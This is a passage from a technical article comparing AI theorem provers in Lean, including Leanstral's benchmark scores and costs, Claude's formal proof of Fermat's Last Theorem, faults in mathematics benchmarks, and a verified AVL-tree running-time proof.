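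In July, Mistral gave the older model's pass@8 score as 31.9. The March table lists 31.0 for eight attempts and 31.9 for sixteen, so someone probably copied the wrong row. A fresh run of the benchmark is less likely, because the pass@1 score is the same in both announcements. If this was a mistake, it understated the improvement at eight attempts, which is 12.2 points by the March table and 11.3 by the July figures.

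Mistral says that version 1.5 beats Opus 4.6 "at one-seventh the cost". This comparison is more favorable to Mistral than the one in March, because the cheaper model now also has the higher score. If Mistral used its March figure for Opus, eight attempts by version 1.5 cost about $236, or $30 each. The March model cost $18 per attempt, so version 1.5 apparently uses more tokens per attempt.

Opus still leads by 39.6 to 28.9 when both models get only one attempt. In March, jasonjmcghee asked whether Mistral had tested Haiku and Sonnet with two attempts, and nobody in the discussion answered. The same question applies to Opus. If a second attempt had helped Opus as much as it helped the March Leanstral, Opus would have reached 44.0, slightly above version 1.5's best score, at about 14 times the price. The July result favours Leanstral for someone with a fixed budget.

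The July announcement used the same version of Opus as the March one, and Anthropic has since replaced all three Claude models in the table. The scores show how Leanstral compared with its rivals in early 2026, but they are no longer a guide to which model to choose. The August developments on the theorem itself better indicate how much the general models have improved.

### A complete proof in 11 days

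Tianyi Peng, a researcher at Anthropic whose group at Columbia University builds tools for formalising mathematics with AI, wanted to know whether Claude could make progress on Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean, and Claude finished the proof. Anthropic's timeline, *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean*, dates the run from 7 to 17 August 2026.

| Measure | Claude's formal proof |
|---|---|
| Time | 11 days |
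| Lean code | 13 million lines, more than five times the size of Mathlib |
| Theorems proved | 30,300, of which the final proof uses 29,500 |
| Output tokens | About 6 billion |
| Model | An internal general-purpose model, roughly comparable to Claude Fable 5.1 |
| Axioms | Lean's three standard ones |

Dozens of Claude agents worked together, following a simplified version of Wiles's proof. Peng guided the mathematics only through occasional remarks about what to do next, such as a request to finish one of the major theorems soon.

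In Claude's first attempts, the agents made some early progress, then lost track of the project's state and stopped working together effectively. They succeeded after Peng moved them to Prove2Me, a platform he and his colleagues had designed for this kind of work. It keeps a graph of theorem statements and their dependencies, from which each agent can choose what to prove next. It also stores statements and proofs in separate files, which speeds up compilation, and describes each statement in ordinary language so that other agents can find and reuse it. This is further evidence of how much a result in Lean can depend on the program around the model.

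A complete proof of Fermat's Last Theorem is in one respect easier to check than a single pull request. The theorem's statement involves only whole numbers, addition and powers. A separate program confirmed that the statement Claude proved matches the one in Mathlib, and Lean checked the proof. If one of Claude's thousands of intermediate definitions didn't match the concept it was named after, the proof would still be valid, because Lean checked it using the definitions as written. In FLTEval, however, the intermediate definitions are part of the answer, and a wrong one is a failure even if every proof compiles.

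Buzzard called the proof an "extraordinary autoformalization achievement". He also concluded that such machine-written formalisations were now robust enough for others to build on.

The run far exceeded the budget of an FLTEval task. It used about 200,000 output tokens per theorem proved, on a model that was not available to the public. But Anthropic also reports a much smaller experiment, in which researchers took three days and three personal Claude subscriptions to formalise Vinogradov's theorem that every sufficiently large odd number is the sum of three primes. If results like this become routine, Leanstral's low price will matter less to individual mathematicians, who may already have a subscription.

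Claude's proof also makes FLTEval harder to use as a test of new models. Anthropic put the whole proof on GitHub, so future training data may contain formal proofs of much of what Buzzard's contributors are trying to prove. A model would still have to adapt them to the definitions in Buzzard's repository, but that is more like translating Imp than finding a proof.

Work on Buzzard's project continues. On 4 September, ajs1998 (2026) posted a statement on Hacker News, evidently written by Buzzard. Its author, a mathematician funded by Britain's EPSRC to formalise the theorem, explains why he still has work to do. He had promised the EPSRC only to reduce the theorem to results known in the 1980s, so Claude's proof goes further than he had planned to go. But he had also promised other things, beginning with more pull requests. Reservoir (2026), the index of Lean packages, lists a new build of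 his repository on 19 September, a month after Claude had finished.

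## Solving competition and algebra problems

Competition problems are easier to score than pull requests because the benchmark supplies every definition and the statement to prove. The model writes only the proof, and Lean can check it. In July, Mistral AI published version 1.5's results on four such benchmarks: miniF2F, PutnamBench, FATE-H and FATE-X. Outsiders have also tested both versions of Leanstral on such problems.

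### The benchmarks and a sample problem

miniF2F has 488 problems, ranging from school exercises to the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). One of the easiest defines an operation by a ∗ b = aᵇ + bᵃ and asks for a proof that 2 ∗ 6 = 100.

PutnamBench has 672 problems from the Putnam competition. When Tsoukalas, Lee and colleagues presented it in *PutnamBench* (2024), it had 640 problems in Lean, and no method they tested could solve more than 1% of them. In a post to Lean users that July, George Tsoukalas said the methods had solved one problem in Lean in total.

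FATE-H and FATE-X each have 100 problems in abstract and commutative algebra, which study structures such as groups and rings. According to *FATE* (2025), the H problems are at the level of honours exams or graduate courses, and the X problems are at the level of PhD qualifying exams or beyond. Both sets require proofs from abstract properties instead of calculation. Lean's algebra libraries are already good enough to state such problems with few new definitions.

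Problem A4 of the 2005 Putnam competition is about a square grid with n rows and n columns, in which every entry is 1 or −1. Any two rows are orthogonal, meaning that if you multiply them entry by entry and add up the products, you get 0. Suppose that a of the rows and b of the columns cross only at entries equal to 1. The task is to show that ab is at most n. Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026) reproduce the Lean version in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, a study of errors in benchmarks and in the way people score them:

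```lean
theorem putnam_2005_a4
    (n : ℕ) (H : Matrix (Fin n) (Fin n) ℝ) (a b : ℕ)
    (S : Matrix (Fin a) (Fin b) ℝ) (npos : n ≥ 1)
    (Hentries : ∀ i j : Fin n, H i j = 1 ∨ H i j = -1)
    (Hortho : H.HasOrthogonalRows)
    (hab : 1 ≤ a ∧ a ≤ n ∧ 1 ≤ b ∧ b ≤ n)
    (Ssub : ∃ (rri : Fin a → Fin n) (cri : Fin b → Fin n),
      rri.Injective ∧ cri.Injective ∧ S = H.submatrix rri cri)
    (Sentries : ∀ (i : Fin a) (j : Fin b), S i j = 1) :
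    a * b ≤ n
```

The functions `rri` and `cri` pick the rows and columns, and `Injective` rules out picking the same one twice. A short proof starts by adding up the a chosen rows to get a single row v:

$$a^2 b \;\le\; \lVert v\rVert^2 \;=\; a n$$

Each row of the grid has squared length n. Because the rows are orthogonal, v, the sum of the a chosen rows, has squared length a·n. In each of the b chosen columns, v has the entry a, so these columns contribute a²b to that squared length. Therefore a²b ≤ a·n, and dividing by a gives ab ≤ n.

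A Lean proof has to spell out steps that a human reader fills in. The squared lengths add up only if the chosen rows are distinct, and the b columns contribute a²b only if those columns are distinct, so the proof has to use both `Injective` hypotheses. The division at the end also requires that a isn't 0.

Some Putnam problems ask for an answer as well as a proof, and a Lean statement can include the answer. Problem B4 of 2007, for example, asks how many pairs of polynomials satisfy a certain equation. The Lean version that Ammanamanchi and colleagues print already contains the answer, 2ⁿ⁺¹, so the prover only has to show that it is right. PutnamBench ranks provers that are given the answers separately from those that aren't. Mistral does not say which condition applied to Leanstral.

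### The results of version 1.5

| Benchmark | Problems | Solved by version 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| miniF2F | 488 | All |
| PutnamBench | 672 | 587 (87.4%) |
| FATE-H | 100 | 87 |
| FATE-X | 100 | 34 |

The perfect score on miniF2F does little to distinguish Leanstral from its rivals, because several provers now solve all or nearly all of it. FATE-X is more informative. Version 1.5 solved 87 FATE-H problems but only 34 FATE-X problems, so it is far from reliable on algebra at the level of a PhD exam. Even so, both scores were records in July, according to Mistral, which compared them with the scores of three other provers.

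### What a larger token budget buys

For PutnamBench, Mistral also reports how the result depends on the number of tokens each attempt may use. All the figures are for pass@8. The last two columns are calculated from Mistral's figures:

| Budget per attempt | Solved | Newly solved | Share of the unsolved problems | Tokens per extra problem, at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 44 | | | |
| 200,000 | 244 | 200 | 32% | 3.8 million |
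| 1 million | 493 | 249 | 58% | 11 million |
| 4 million | 587 | 94 | 53% | 46 million |

The last column assumes that a user continues all eight attempts at each unsolved problem up to the new limit. At 1 million tokens, 179 problems remain unsolved. Raising the limit to 4 million solves 94 of them and uses up to 3 million more tokens per attempt, or up to 4.3 billion in total. Each extra problem solved at this stage therefore takes about twelve times as many tokens as one solved when the limit rises from 50,000 to 200,000.

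Each doubling of the token budget added about 100 problems up to 1 million tokens but only 47 after that, mostly because few problems were left. Each doubling solved about 31% of the remaining problems, both between 200,000 and 1 million tokens and between 1 million and 4 million. If that rate held for one more doubling, version 1.5 would solve about 26 more problems with 8 million tokens. It might not hold, because the problems still unsolved are presumably the hardest.

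An attempt of 200,000 tokens still fits within the part of the context window that Mistral recommends using. Version 1.5 solved 343 problems only with larger budgets, and most of these probably required at least one compaction, so the model must often have continued successfully from a summary of its own work. Its training included practice at this, which seems to have helped.

Mistral calls this the strongest "test-time scaling" (improvement from more computing at the time of use) it has seen in a model for formal reasoning. The gains are large, but the results at every budget use eight attempts, so the figures don't show whether a user with a fixed amount of computing would do better with one attempt of 4 million tokens or eight of 500,000.

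### Where the $4 comes from

Mistral puts the cost of version 1.5 on PutnamBench at about $4 per problem. It lists the hosted model at $0, so this figure, like its FLTEval costs, is not what users paid. Mistral does not give the price per token it assumed.

At $4 per problem, the assumed price was roughly between 12 cents and $1 per million tokens, provided that the $4 includes failed attempts. If all eight attempts at each of the 85 unsolved problems ran to the limit, they used 2.7 billion tokens, or about 4 million for each of the 672 problems in the benchmark. If every attempt at every problem had run to the limit, the average would have been 32 million.

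Mistral's estimate is probably close to what Leanstral would have cost a paying user. *Evaluation of LLMs for Mathematical Formalization in Lean* (Klingner, Bladek et al., 2026) lists May prices for two other open models of about 120 billion parameters. Providers charged $0.15 and $0.30 per million input tokens and $0.60 and $0.90 per million output tokens.

### Seed-Prover 1.5 and Aleph Prover

According to Mistral, version 1.5 solved seven more PutnamBench problems than ByteDance's Seed-Prover 1.5, which cost an estimated $300 or more per problem. But Seed-Prover's result comes from an earlier edition of the benchmark with 660 problems. *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification* lists it as 87.9%, or 580 problems, a slightly larger share than Leanstral's 87.4%. If the current edition kept those 660 problems and added twelve, version 1.5 solved between 575 and 587 of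 the 660, about as many as Seed-Prover.

The $300 covers Seed-Prover's full budget of ten days on an H20, an Nvidia chip, which comes to $1.25 an hour. Easy problems presumably take much less. If Mistral's $4 is an average, the company is comparing its typical cost with a competitor's maximum. Leanstral is probably still much cheaper, since even a tenth of $300 is well above $4.

Aleph Prover, from the company Logical Intelligence, solved more problems than version 1.5, at what Mistral gives as $54 to $68 each. These are the averages from two runs in the winter, the earlier of which appears in Logical Intelligence's *Aleph prover* (2025). The company finished the benchmark in August:

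| Date of Aleph's result | Solved | Average cost per solved problem |
|---|---|---|
| 22 December 2025 | 637 | $54 |
| 6 January 2026 | 668 | $68 |
| 25 August 2026 | 672 | $74 |

If these averages cover all the problems solved up to each date, the 31 that Logical Intelligence added in January cost about $350 each. A prover's average therefore depends heavily on how many of the hardest problems it solves. In Logical Intelligence's August figures, the cheapest proof cost 9 cents and the most expensive cost $1,468.74. The company first set a limit of $100 per problem, then retried the failures with $300 and then $1,000. A fair comparison would include only the 587 problems that version 1.5 also solved, and Aleph's average on those would almost certainly be lower than $74.

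Aleph's August total was $49,714, compared with about $2,700 for Leanstral at $4 per problem. Aleph solved 85 more problems for the extra $47,000, or about $550 for each additional problem. Someone who needs a particular hard theorem might pay that, but someone with thousands of routine lemmas would not.

### The record since July

Aleph achieved a perfect score on PutnamBench in August, so no prover can beat that record. *Humanize Olympiad Agents* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) lists two other perfect scores, one by the paper's own system, HOA, running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and one by a prover from the company Harmonic.

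Amazon's EasyProver came close in October, solving 669 of 672 problems in a single run. It runs Anthropic's Fable 5, so an off-the-shelf general model in a good harness solved 82 more problems than the specialised Leanstral 1.5 had in July. In EasyProver, an agent can hand a lemma or an alternative approach to subagents, each of which starts with an empty history and a private copy of the project. A subagent may make dozens of tool calls and return only the finished lemma, so its failed attempts don't fill up the parent agent's context. The hardest proofs used more than 300 subagents.

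Zhang and colleagues measured how much a harness can improve a model's results. The harness, HOA, has one agent write a proof and another review it, and repeats this until both the reviewer and an independent Lean checker accept the result. It also keeps lemmas from earlier accepted proofs. The table shows how many of the first 50 PutnamBench problems each model solved in three settings. Zhang and colleagues call these results provisional.

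| Model | Direct request | Codex, a coding agent | HOA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3 | 46 | 50 |
| Kimi K3 | 1 | 4 | 47 |
| GLM-5.3 | 0 | 2 | 25 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0 | 4 | 13 |

The last three are open-weight models, so Kimi K3 is an alternative to Leanstral, but at 2.8 trillion parameters it is more than twenty times as large. HOA uses more computing time than a single agent, which may explain part of its advantage.

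Mistral also seems to have improved its own result. Zhang and colleagues credit a "Mistral Prover" with 658 of 672 problems, citing an August report by Mistral AI titled *Leanstral*. Their table does not give the version or the token budget. At the rate of improvement in the July figures, getting from 587 to 658 by raising the budget alone would take more than 100 million tokens per attempt. Mistral more likely changed the model or the method, so the 658 probably did not come from the July set-up.

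With PutnamBench finished, researchers need harder problems. lean-eval's *Lean AI formalization leaderboard* collects theorems that people have proved on paper. When it launched, its organisers expected most of these theorems to be beyond publicly available models. GPT-5.6 solved 112 of the leaderboard's 304 problems and HOA solved 251. Zhang and colleagues report that this put HOA first, but lean-eval has also shown Axiom Math's prover first, with 264. Mistral reported no score on this benchmark in July.

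### Faulty problems and a false proof

Like CLEVER, mathematics benchmarks can contain wrong statements. Ammanamanchi and colleagues looked for such faults in miniF2F and four other benchmarks, but not in PutnamBench or FATE. They wrote programs that flag suspicious patterns, such as division by a number that might be 0, and search for counterexamples and contradictory hypotheses.

Across 13 variants of the five benchmarks, the programs produced 4,833 warnings. In 398 cases they also produced a machine-checkable proof of the fault. Half of these come from one benchmark, ProverBench, and concern its use of axioms or `sorry`. The totals are not error rates, because the same problem may appear in several variants and a warning may be a false alarm.

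miniF2F has many variants, and their statements differ. In one of them, the problem about 2 ∗ 6 has become the bare calculation 2⁶ + 6² = 100, without the operation. A problem from the 1983 IMO asks for a proof of an inequality and for the cases in which the two sides are equal, but several variants leave out the second part. Both changes make the benchmark easier.

Other faults make a perfect score impossible on some variants. Ammanamanchi and colleagues found counterexamples to three statements in each of the two variants called miniF2F-v2, and to five in an early Lean 4 version. Nobody can prove those eleven statements as written. They found no proven faults in a variant from Harmonic. Mistral does not say which variant it used for version 1.5. A score of 100% means that Mistral used a variant without false statements, corrected the false ones, or counted disproofs as solutions.

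To measure the effect on scores, Ammanamanchi and colleagues corrected 20 problems with proven faults. Two small provers had solved none of the originals. After the corrections, one solved three and the other solved two. In ProofNet, where many statements were too weak, corrections lowered the scores. The two effects can partly cancel out, so a plausible overall score doesn't show that the problems are sound.

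Some of PutnamBench's Lean statements have also been wrong. Logical Intelligence reports that Aleph found counterexamples to 15 of them while working toward the January score. By August, the company had proposed corrections to 28 problems, and PutnamBench's maintainers had accepted them all. Aleph could spot where a Lean statement didn't match the English problem because it was given both. Some of Leanstral's 85 failures may have been on statements that were false at the time, depending on which edition Mistral used.

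Scoring can also go wrong when the statement is correct. DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, an earlier open model, produced a "proof" of the 2005 grid problem that the kernel never checked. The proof called `apply?`, a tactic that searches for a suitable lemma and, in Lean versions before 4.20.0, could insert a hidden `sorry`. A second error then made Lean silently drop the theorem before it reached the kernel. A script that looked only for error messages would have counted the problem as solved. Lean's developers have since fixed the bug, and the August and October results above come from runs with stricter checks or from submissions that the benchmark's maintainers verified.

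### An outside test of the March model

Klingner and colleagues, at the University of Washington, compared 14 models, including the March Leanstral, on 50 problems from miniF2F and 50 from miniCTX. In miniCTX, new definitions and lemmas come before each theorem, as in a real project. Each model had 32 tries at a problem under two conditions. The tries were independent in repeated sampling, while in refinement the model received its previous proof and Lean's error messages and tried to fix the errors. The model had no tools and could use up to 16,384 tokens per try.

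On miniF2F, refinement raised the March model's score by 28 percentage points over repeated sampling, or 14 problems. The average gain across models was 7.7 points, and this was the largest. Mistral's training for agent work may explain it, since refinement resembles what an agent does after a failed build. On miniCTX the gain was only 2 points, or one problem. Each refinement result comes from one run, so small differences are not meaningful, but a difference of 14 problems is hard to attribute to chance.

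On miniCTX, with repeated sampling, Leanstral and the two other specialised provers scored more than 20 points below the worst general model. The result is awkward for Mistral, which presented the March model as one for realistic repositories. Klingner and colleagues suggest that the specialised models may be overfitted to benchmarks like miniF2F, which give little context before the theorem.

The lack of tools is another possible reason. Invented names accounted for 13.2% of the March model's failures, against 7.7% for all the models together, and a Lean search tool would have caught many of them. But the general models had no tools either, and they did better. At the least, the March model depends more than they do on the program around it. Sending it a theorem and a page of definitions in a single request is likely to give poor results.

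### Version 1.5 as part of a larger system

*MAGENTA* (Leang, Li et al., 2026) uses Leanstral 1.5 as the prover in a system that starts from a problem in English. One model solves the problem in ordinary language, and another writes a Lean statement that includes the proposed answer. A third model checks whether this statement matches the problem. If it does, Leanstral tries to prove it. When a proof fails, the third model checks whether the mathematics or only the Lean code was wrong, and sends the problem back to the appropriate model.

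The judge is needed because Leanstral may prove the wrong statement. When Leang and colleagues tested the system on the 30 problems of the 2026 AIME with the statement check turned off, it certified 11 answers, five of which were wrong. With the check on, it certified 19, all correct.

Leang and colleagues also found that using error messages helped more than starting over. With a small 7-billion-parameter model for reasoning, the full system solved all six problems of the 2026 IMO. It solved only one when it discarded the messages and made 8 to 16 independent attempts. This is consistent with the large gain from refinement on miniF2F.

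They then compared Leanstral with Codex, running GPT-5.6 Sol, as the prover. With either one, the system eventually solved every problem on the 2026 AIME. With Leanstral, it solved 42% of the problems without a failed outside check, compared with 17% with Codex. (No whole number of the 30 problems rounds to 42%, so these percentages may come from part of the test or from an average.) Leanstral's finished proofs were also about half as long as Codex's.

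An outside check fails only when the prover returns a proof that Lean rejects. Leanstral can try and reject hundreds of proofs before returning one, and Leang and colleagues count those attempts separately. On the successful runs, it took about 300 internal calls to solve half of the problems and up to 3,000 to solve all of them. Codex performs better than Leanstral when these calls are included.

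Neither count shows which prover needs less computing. Codex also makes internal calls before it returns a proof but does not report how many, so Leang and colleagues could give only a lower bound for it. The outside count may still be more useful to someone who pays for each Codex request but runs Leanstral on their own hardware.

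## Proving the running time of a balanced tree

Version 1.5 has also proved a theorem about how fast a program runs, whereas the theorem about the Imp program `plus2` concerned a program's result. Mistral AI reports in its July announcement that the model worked on a "real implementation" of AVL trees, a data structure that keeps its entries in order, and proved that inserting or deleting an entry in a tree of n entries takes O(log n) steps. The run used more than 2.7 million tokens, many times what fits in the context window, and went through 22 compactions.

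### AVL trees

A binary search tree stores each entry in a node, with smaller entries in the subtree to its left and larger ones in the subtree to its right. A search starts at the top and goes down one level at a time, so the time it takes depends on the tree's height, which is the number of levels. In a plain search tree, inserting the numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on in order puts each one to the right of the one before, so a million entries produce a tree a million levels high.

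Georgy Adelson-Velsky and Evgenii Landis published a remedy in 1962. In their trees, the heights of the two subtrees below any node differ by at most one. When an insertion or deletion breaks this rule, the program repairs the tree with a rotation, which rearranges a few neighbouring nodes and keeps the entries in order. Lecture slides from the University of Illinois list four kinds of rotation. Each takes constant time, however large the tree, because the subtrees below the rearranged nodes stay as they are.

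O(log n) means that, for some constant C, the number of steps is at most C · log₂ n for all large enough n. Doubling the number of entries raises this bound by only C steps. The proof bounds both the number of steps per level and the number of levels.

### Counting steps with TimeM

In Lean's logic a function has a result but no duration, so the author of a program has to build the step count into it. Mistral's implementation does this with something called TimeM, which the announcement does not define. The name and the description fit the TimeM that Barrett, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2026), in *CSLib*, present as part of a new computer science library for Lean. Slightly simplified, it looks like this:

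```lean
structure TimeM (α : Type) where
  ret : α
  time : Nat

def TimeM.pure (a : α) : TimeM α := ⟨a, 0⟩

def TimeM.bind (m : TimeM α) (f : α → TimeM β) : TimeM β :=
  let r := f m.ret
  ⟨r.ret, m.time + r.time⟩

def TimeM.tick (c : Nat) : TimeM Unit := ⟨(), c⟩

instance : Monad TimeM where
  pure := TimeM.pure
  bind := TimeM.bind
```

An object of type `TimeM α` is a pair of a value, `ret`, and a number of steps, `time`. TimeM is a monad, a standard pattern for chaining computations that carry something extra along with their results. `pure` returns a value at no cost, and `tick` adds steps to the count. `bind` hands the result of one computation to the next and adds up their costs. Here is insertion into a plain search tree, without rebalancing:

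```lean
inductive Tree
  | leaf
  | node (l : Tree) (k : Nat) (r : Tree)

def put (x : Nat) : Tree → TimeM Tree
  | .leaf => pure (.node .leaf x .leaf)
  | .node l k r => do
    TimeM.tick 1
    if x < k then
      let l' ← put x l
      return .node l' k r
    else
      let r' ← put x r
      return .node l k r'
```

Lean translates the lines after `do` into a chain of `bind`s. This version counts one step for each node it passes. If a tree has 5 at the top and 3 and 8 below it, inserting 4 passes 5 and 3, so `time` is 2.

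### Why the proof is laborious

To bound the time, a prover has to unfold each `bind`, one layer of the monad after another. CSLib's documentation includes the equation that does this:

```lean
(m >>= f).time = m.time + (f m.ret).time
```

The sign `>>=` stands for `bind`. On the right, the cost of the second computation depends on the value that the first one returned. In `put` this causes no trouble, because rebuilding the node costs nothing whatever the value is. AVL insertion, however, passes the new subtree to a rebalancing function. For an entry that belongs on the left, the time is

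$$\text{time}(\text{insert}(x,t)) = a + \text{time}(\text{insert}(x,l)) + \text{time}(\text{balance}(l',k,r))$$

where a is the cost of comparing x with the entry k at the top, and l′ is the tree that the inner insertion returns. The prover doesn't know the shape of l′, and the cost of rebalancing depends on it. It has to split the proof into cases:

| Left subtree after the insertion | What the program does |
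|---|---|
| At most one level higher than the right | No rotation |
| Two levels higher, mainly on its own left side | One rotation |
| Two levels higher, mainly on its own right side | A double rotation |

The mirror images and the case where x is already in the tree bring the total to seven cases. A real program usually has more, including branches that can never run, such as a rotation of an empty tree. Lean still requires the proof to bound the running time of these branches or prove that they can't run. In every case, the prover has to unfold the monad again until only numbers remain.

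Barrett and colleagues designed TimeM to let people prove correctness from `ret` and running time from `time` separately. The two proofs are harder to separate for AVL trees because the shape of one step's result determines the running time of the next step.

The rest is structural induction, in which the prover assumes the claim for the subtrees and derives it for the whole tree. Mistral reports a bound for insertion of 48 steps per unit of height plus a constant, here c. Suppose that the work at a single node never exceeds 48 steps. The inner insertion goes into a subtree of height at most h − 1, so the total is at most

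$$48 + \big(48(h-1) + c\big) = 48h + c$$

A bound of 1,000 steps per level would also have given O(log n), so the model proved more than the claim required. Mistral calls the model's bound "almost tight". The remaining slack likely comes in part from an induction that assumes the most expensive case at each level, and so counts a rotation at every level. An AVL insertion needs at most one repair, because the rotation restores the subtree's old height and leaves every node above it balanced. In a deletion, a rotation can make the subtree shorter and unbalance the node above, so the program may have to rotate all the way up the tree. Mistral doesn't give the constant for insertion or any figure for deletion.

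### From height to number of entries

The second part of the proof has to show that a high AVL tree must contain many entries. Let N(h) be the smallest possible number of entries at height h. Such a tree has one node at the top and a subtree of height h − 1 below it. Its other subtree should be as small as the rule allows, which means height h − 2. Both subtrees should themselves be as small as possible, so

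$$N(h) = N(h-1) + N(h-2) + 1, \qquad N(0) = 0,\quad N(1) = 1$$

The next values are 2, 4, 7 and 12. Adding 1 to each side turns this into the rule for the Fibonacci numbers:

$$N(h) + 1 = \big(N(h-1)+1\big) + \big(N(h-2)+1\big)$$

The golden ratio φ, about 1.618, satisfies φ² = φ + 1, so its powers follow the same rule. N(h) + 1 is at least φʰ for h = 0 and h = 1, and by induction it stays so for every greater height. A tree with n entries and height h therefore satisfies n + 1 ≥ φʰ, and taking logarithms gives

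$$h \le \frac{\log_2(n+1)}{\log_2 \varphi} \approx 1.44\,\log_2(n+1)$$

Together with the reported bound, an insertion takes at most about 69 · log₂(n + 1) steps plus the constant. The exact values of N(h) give slightly sharper numbers for particular sizes:

| Entries | Lowest possible height | Greatest height of an AVL tree | Steps for an insertion, without the constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 | 14 | 672 |
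| 1 million | 20 | 28 | 1,344 |
| 1 billion | 30 | 42 | 2,016 |

An AVL tree with 28 levels has at least 832,039 entries and one with 29 has at least 1,346,268, so an AVL tree with a million entries has at most 28 levels. In the plain tree built from sorted numbers, a search for the last entry would visit all million nodes.

A Lean proof of O(log n) can avoid the golden ratio by using N(h) + 1 ≥ 2(N(h − 2) + 1), which gives h ≤ 2 · log₂(n + 1) with much less work. Mistral says only that the model connected height to size "via a logarithmic relationship".

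### Whoever places the ticks decides the cost

Lean proves that the sum of the ticks stays below the bound, but it does not check whether the ticks are in the right places. CSLib's documentation warns that "time annotations are trusted". Anyone who deleted the line `TimeM.tick 1` from `put` could prove that insertion takes no time.

*Proposal on Time Complexity* (Yingchareonthawornchai, 2025) suggested the method, using merge sort as the example, and Lean users argued about it for weeks. The first version counted 1,000 steps for merging an empty list with a list of 1,000 entries. Alex Meiburg rewrote it to count only comparisons, as is usual for sorting, which reduced the count for that merge to zero. Shreyas Srinivas objected that an author could do real work in an ordinary function, where it isn't counted, and pass the result to the counted program. "He who controls the ticks determines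 the complexity", he wrote, and he was especially worried because CSLib might include AI-generated code. Fabrizio Montesi replied that waiting for a perfect method would lead to less progress, and that the limits could be stated plainly in the documentation.

Both had a point, and CSLib now includes both TimeM and the warning. The objection implies that the number 48 in the AVL proof is meaningless without the program. Counting only comparisons would give one or two per level, so Mistral's implementation presumably also counts small operations such as reading a stored height. Mistral does not say who placed the ticks. If they were in the code before Leanstral started, the model could do little to make its task easier.

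A time bound also doesn't show that the result is correct, since a function that ticks once and returns an empty tree runs in constant time. The bound in terms of n holds only for balanced trees. If the theorem assumes a balanced tree and nobody has proved that insertion returns one, it covers the first insertion but not the second. *AVL Trees* (Nipkow and Pusch, 2025) proves in the proof assistant Isabelle that insertion keeps the tree balanced. Mistral's description doesn't mention such a theorem, though the model may well have needed one.

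### What happens in a compaction

Mistral's published settings for running version 1.5 locally set the compaction threshold at 168,000 tokens, 32,000 below the recommended limit of 200,000. Some room is necessary because the model has to reread its whole history to summarise it. When the history crosses the threshold, according to *Vibe*, the program replaces it with the system instructions and a summary, and starts a new session linked to the old one. Mistral AI's *Configuration reference* for the current Vibe adds that the model doing the work also writes the summary, unless the user chooses another model. If the summarising model reasons for more than about 32,000 tokens before producing a summary, Vibe stops the attempt and sends a shorter request.

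The 22 compactions split the AVL run into 23 stretches of about 120,000 tokens each. This is below the 168,000-token threshold, partly because each new stretch starts with the instructions and the summary already in its context. Mistral may also have used a lower threshold for this run, or counted only some of the tokens.

The model decides what goes into the summary, guided by a prompt built into Vibe. Much of what it needs is stored elsewhere:

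| What the model had before | Where it is afterwards |
|---|---|
| Definitions and finished lemmas | In the Lean files, where Lean can re-check them |
| Unfinished proofs | In the files, marked with `sorry` |
| The project's standing instructions | In `AGENTS.md` |
| The user's request | Among the user's messages, which Vibe keeps |
| The plan and the next step | In the summary |
| Failed attempts and the reasons they failed | In the summary, if the model included them |

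Vibe did not always preserve the user's messages across repeated compactions. NewReleases' *pypi mistral-vibe 2.15.0* lists a fix for this, which matters in a run with 22 compactions. If the request survived only as a summary of a summary, the word "deletion" could drop out, and Lean would accept the remaining half of the work without reporting an error.

The AVL proof suits this way of working. Once the model has saved a lemma about the cost of a double rotation, it needs only the statement, not the page of unfolding behind it. It can also ask the language server for the goal at any `sorry`. If the summary wrongly lists a lemma as finished, the next build will show a warning.

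Lean offers no such protection for the plan. If the model abandoned a good approach because of a mistyped lemma name, and the summary records only that the approach failed, the model may never try it again. If the summary omits the attempt, the model may repeat it and waste another 50,000 tokens. *Compaction*, a guide from the UK's AI Security Institute, describes a partial remedy in other agent software, an option that warns the model before summarizing so it can save important content to a separate memory. A Leanstral user can get a similar effect by asking the model to keep its plan and failed approaches in a notes file.

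Version 1.5 finished the proof after 22 compactions, which is good evidence that it can carry a long proof through them. Mistral does not say how many such runs it tried, so the result is weaker evidence of how reliably the model can do this. At the price Mistral seems to have assumed for PutnamBench, the 2.7 million tokens would cost between 30 cents and $3.

### What outsiders can inspect

Mistral's announcement describes the AVL proof in one paragraph and doesn't link to the proof, the AVL program or a session log. Outsiders therefore cannot read the theorem, see where the ticks are or run Lean on the files. They can download version 1.5 and give it their own AVL tree, which would test the model but not Mistral's result. Vibe saves its sessions to disk by default, so Mistral probably had a full record of the run, including the summaries.

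An earlier case shows why it helps to publish the files. In *Splay trees*, Burns (2025) offered Lean users a set of proofs, created with Claude, about the running time of another kind of search tree. He described them as full proofs without `sorry` and listed the dynamic finger theorem among them. Less than six hours later, Yuyang Zhao, who had not yet read everything in detail, replied that he didn't think the code proved that theorem. Without its files, nobody can raise or settle such a doubt about the AVL proof.

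The task probably couldn't be done by copying an existing Lean proof. In February 2025, Dessertion asked Lean users for a proof that AVL trees have logarithmic depth (*Proof of logarithmic depth for AVL trees?*, 2025). Markus Himmel could offer only proofs about weight-balanced trees, a related structure added to Lean that day. Someone may have published an AVL proof in Lean since then, and many textbooks contain the mathematical argument.

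By October 2026, Lean had been used to prove running times for structures much more complex than textbook trees. *Order Maintenance in Worst-Case Constant Time, Verified* (2026) covers a structure whose operations take a bounded number of steps however many entries it holds. Each AVL operation can be analysed on its own, given a balanced tree, but this proof has to track work that the program spreads over many operations. It does this with one large invariant, a property that every operation preserves. The proofs use the tactic `simp` about 11,000 times, and a clean build takes about eight minutes on 24 processor cores. Mistral has not published the length of the AVL proof or any other comparable figures.

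## Searching Rust code for bugs

In the AVL task, version 1.5 had a definite claim to prove. For the other case study in its July announcement, Mistral AI ran the same model on 57 repositories written in Rust, a language for fast, low-level software, and left it to the model to work out what each piece of code should do. An automated pipeline handled the code in four steps:

1. A program called Aeneas translates the Rust code into Lean.
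2. Leanstral infers what the programmer intended and writes properties that the code should have.
3. Leanstral tries to prove each property, in up to four attempts.
4. If all four fail, Leanstral tries to prove the property's negation, again in up to four attempts.

The pipeline flagged 47 properties as violated. Eleven of them pointed to genuine bugs, including five that nobody had reported on GitHub.

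### How Aeneas represents a crash

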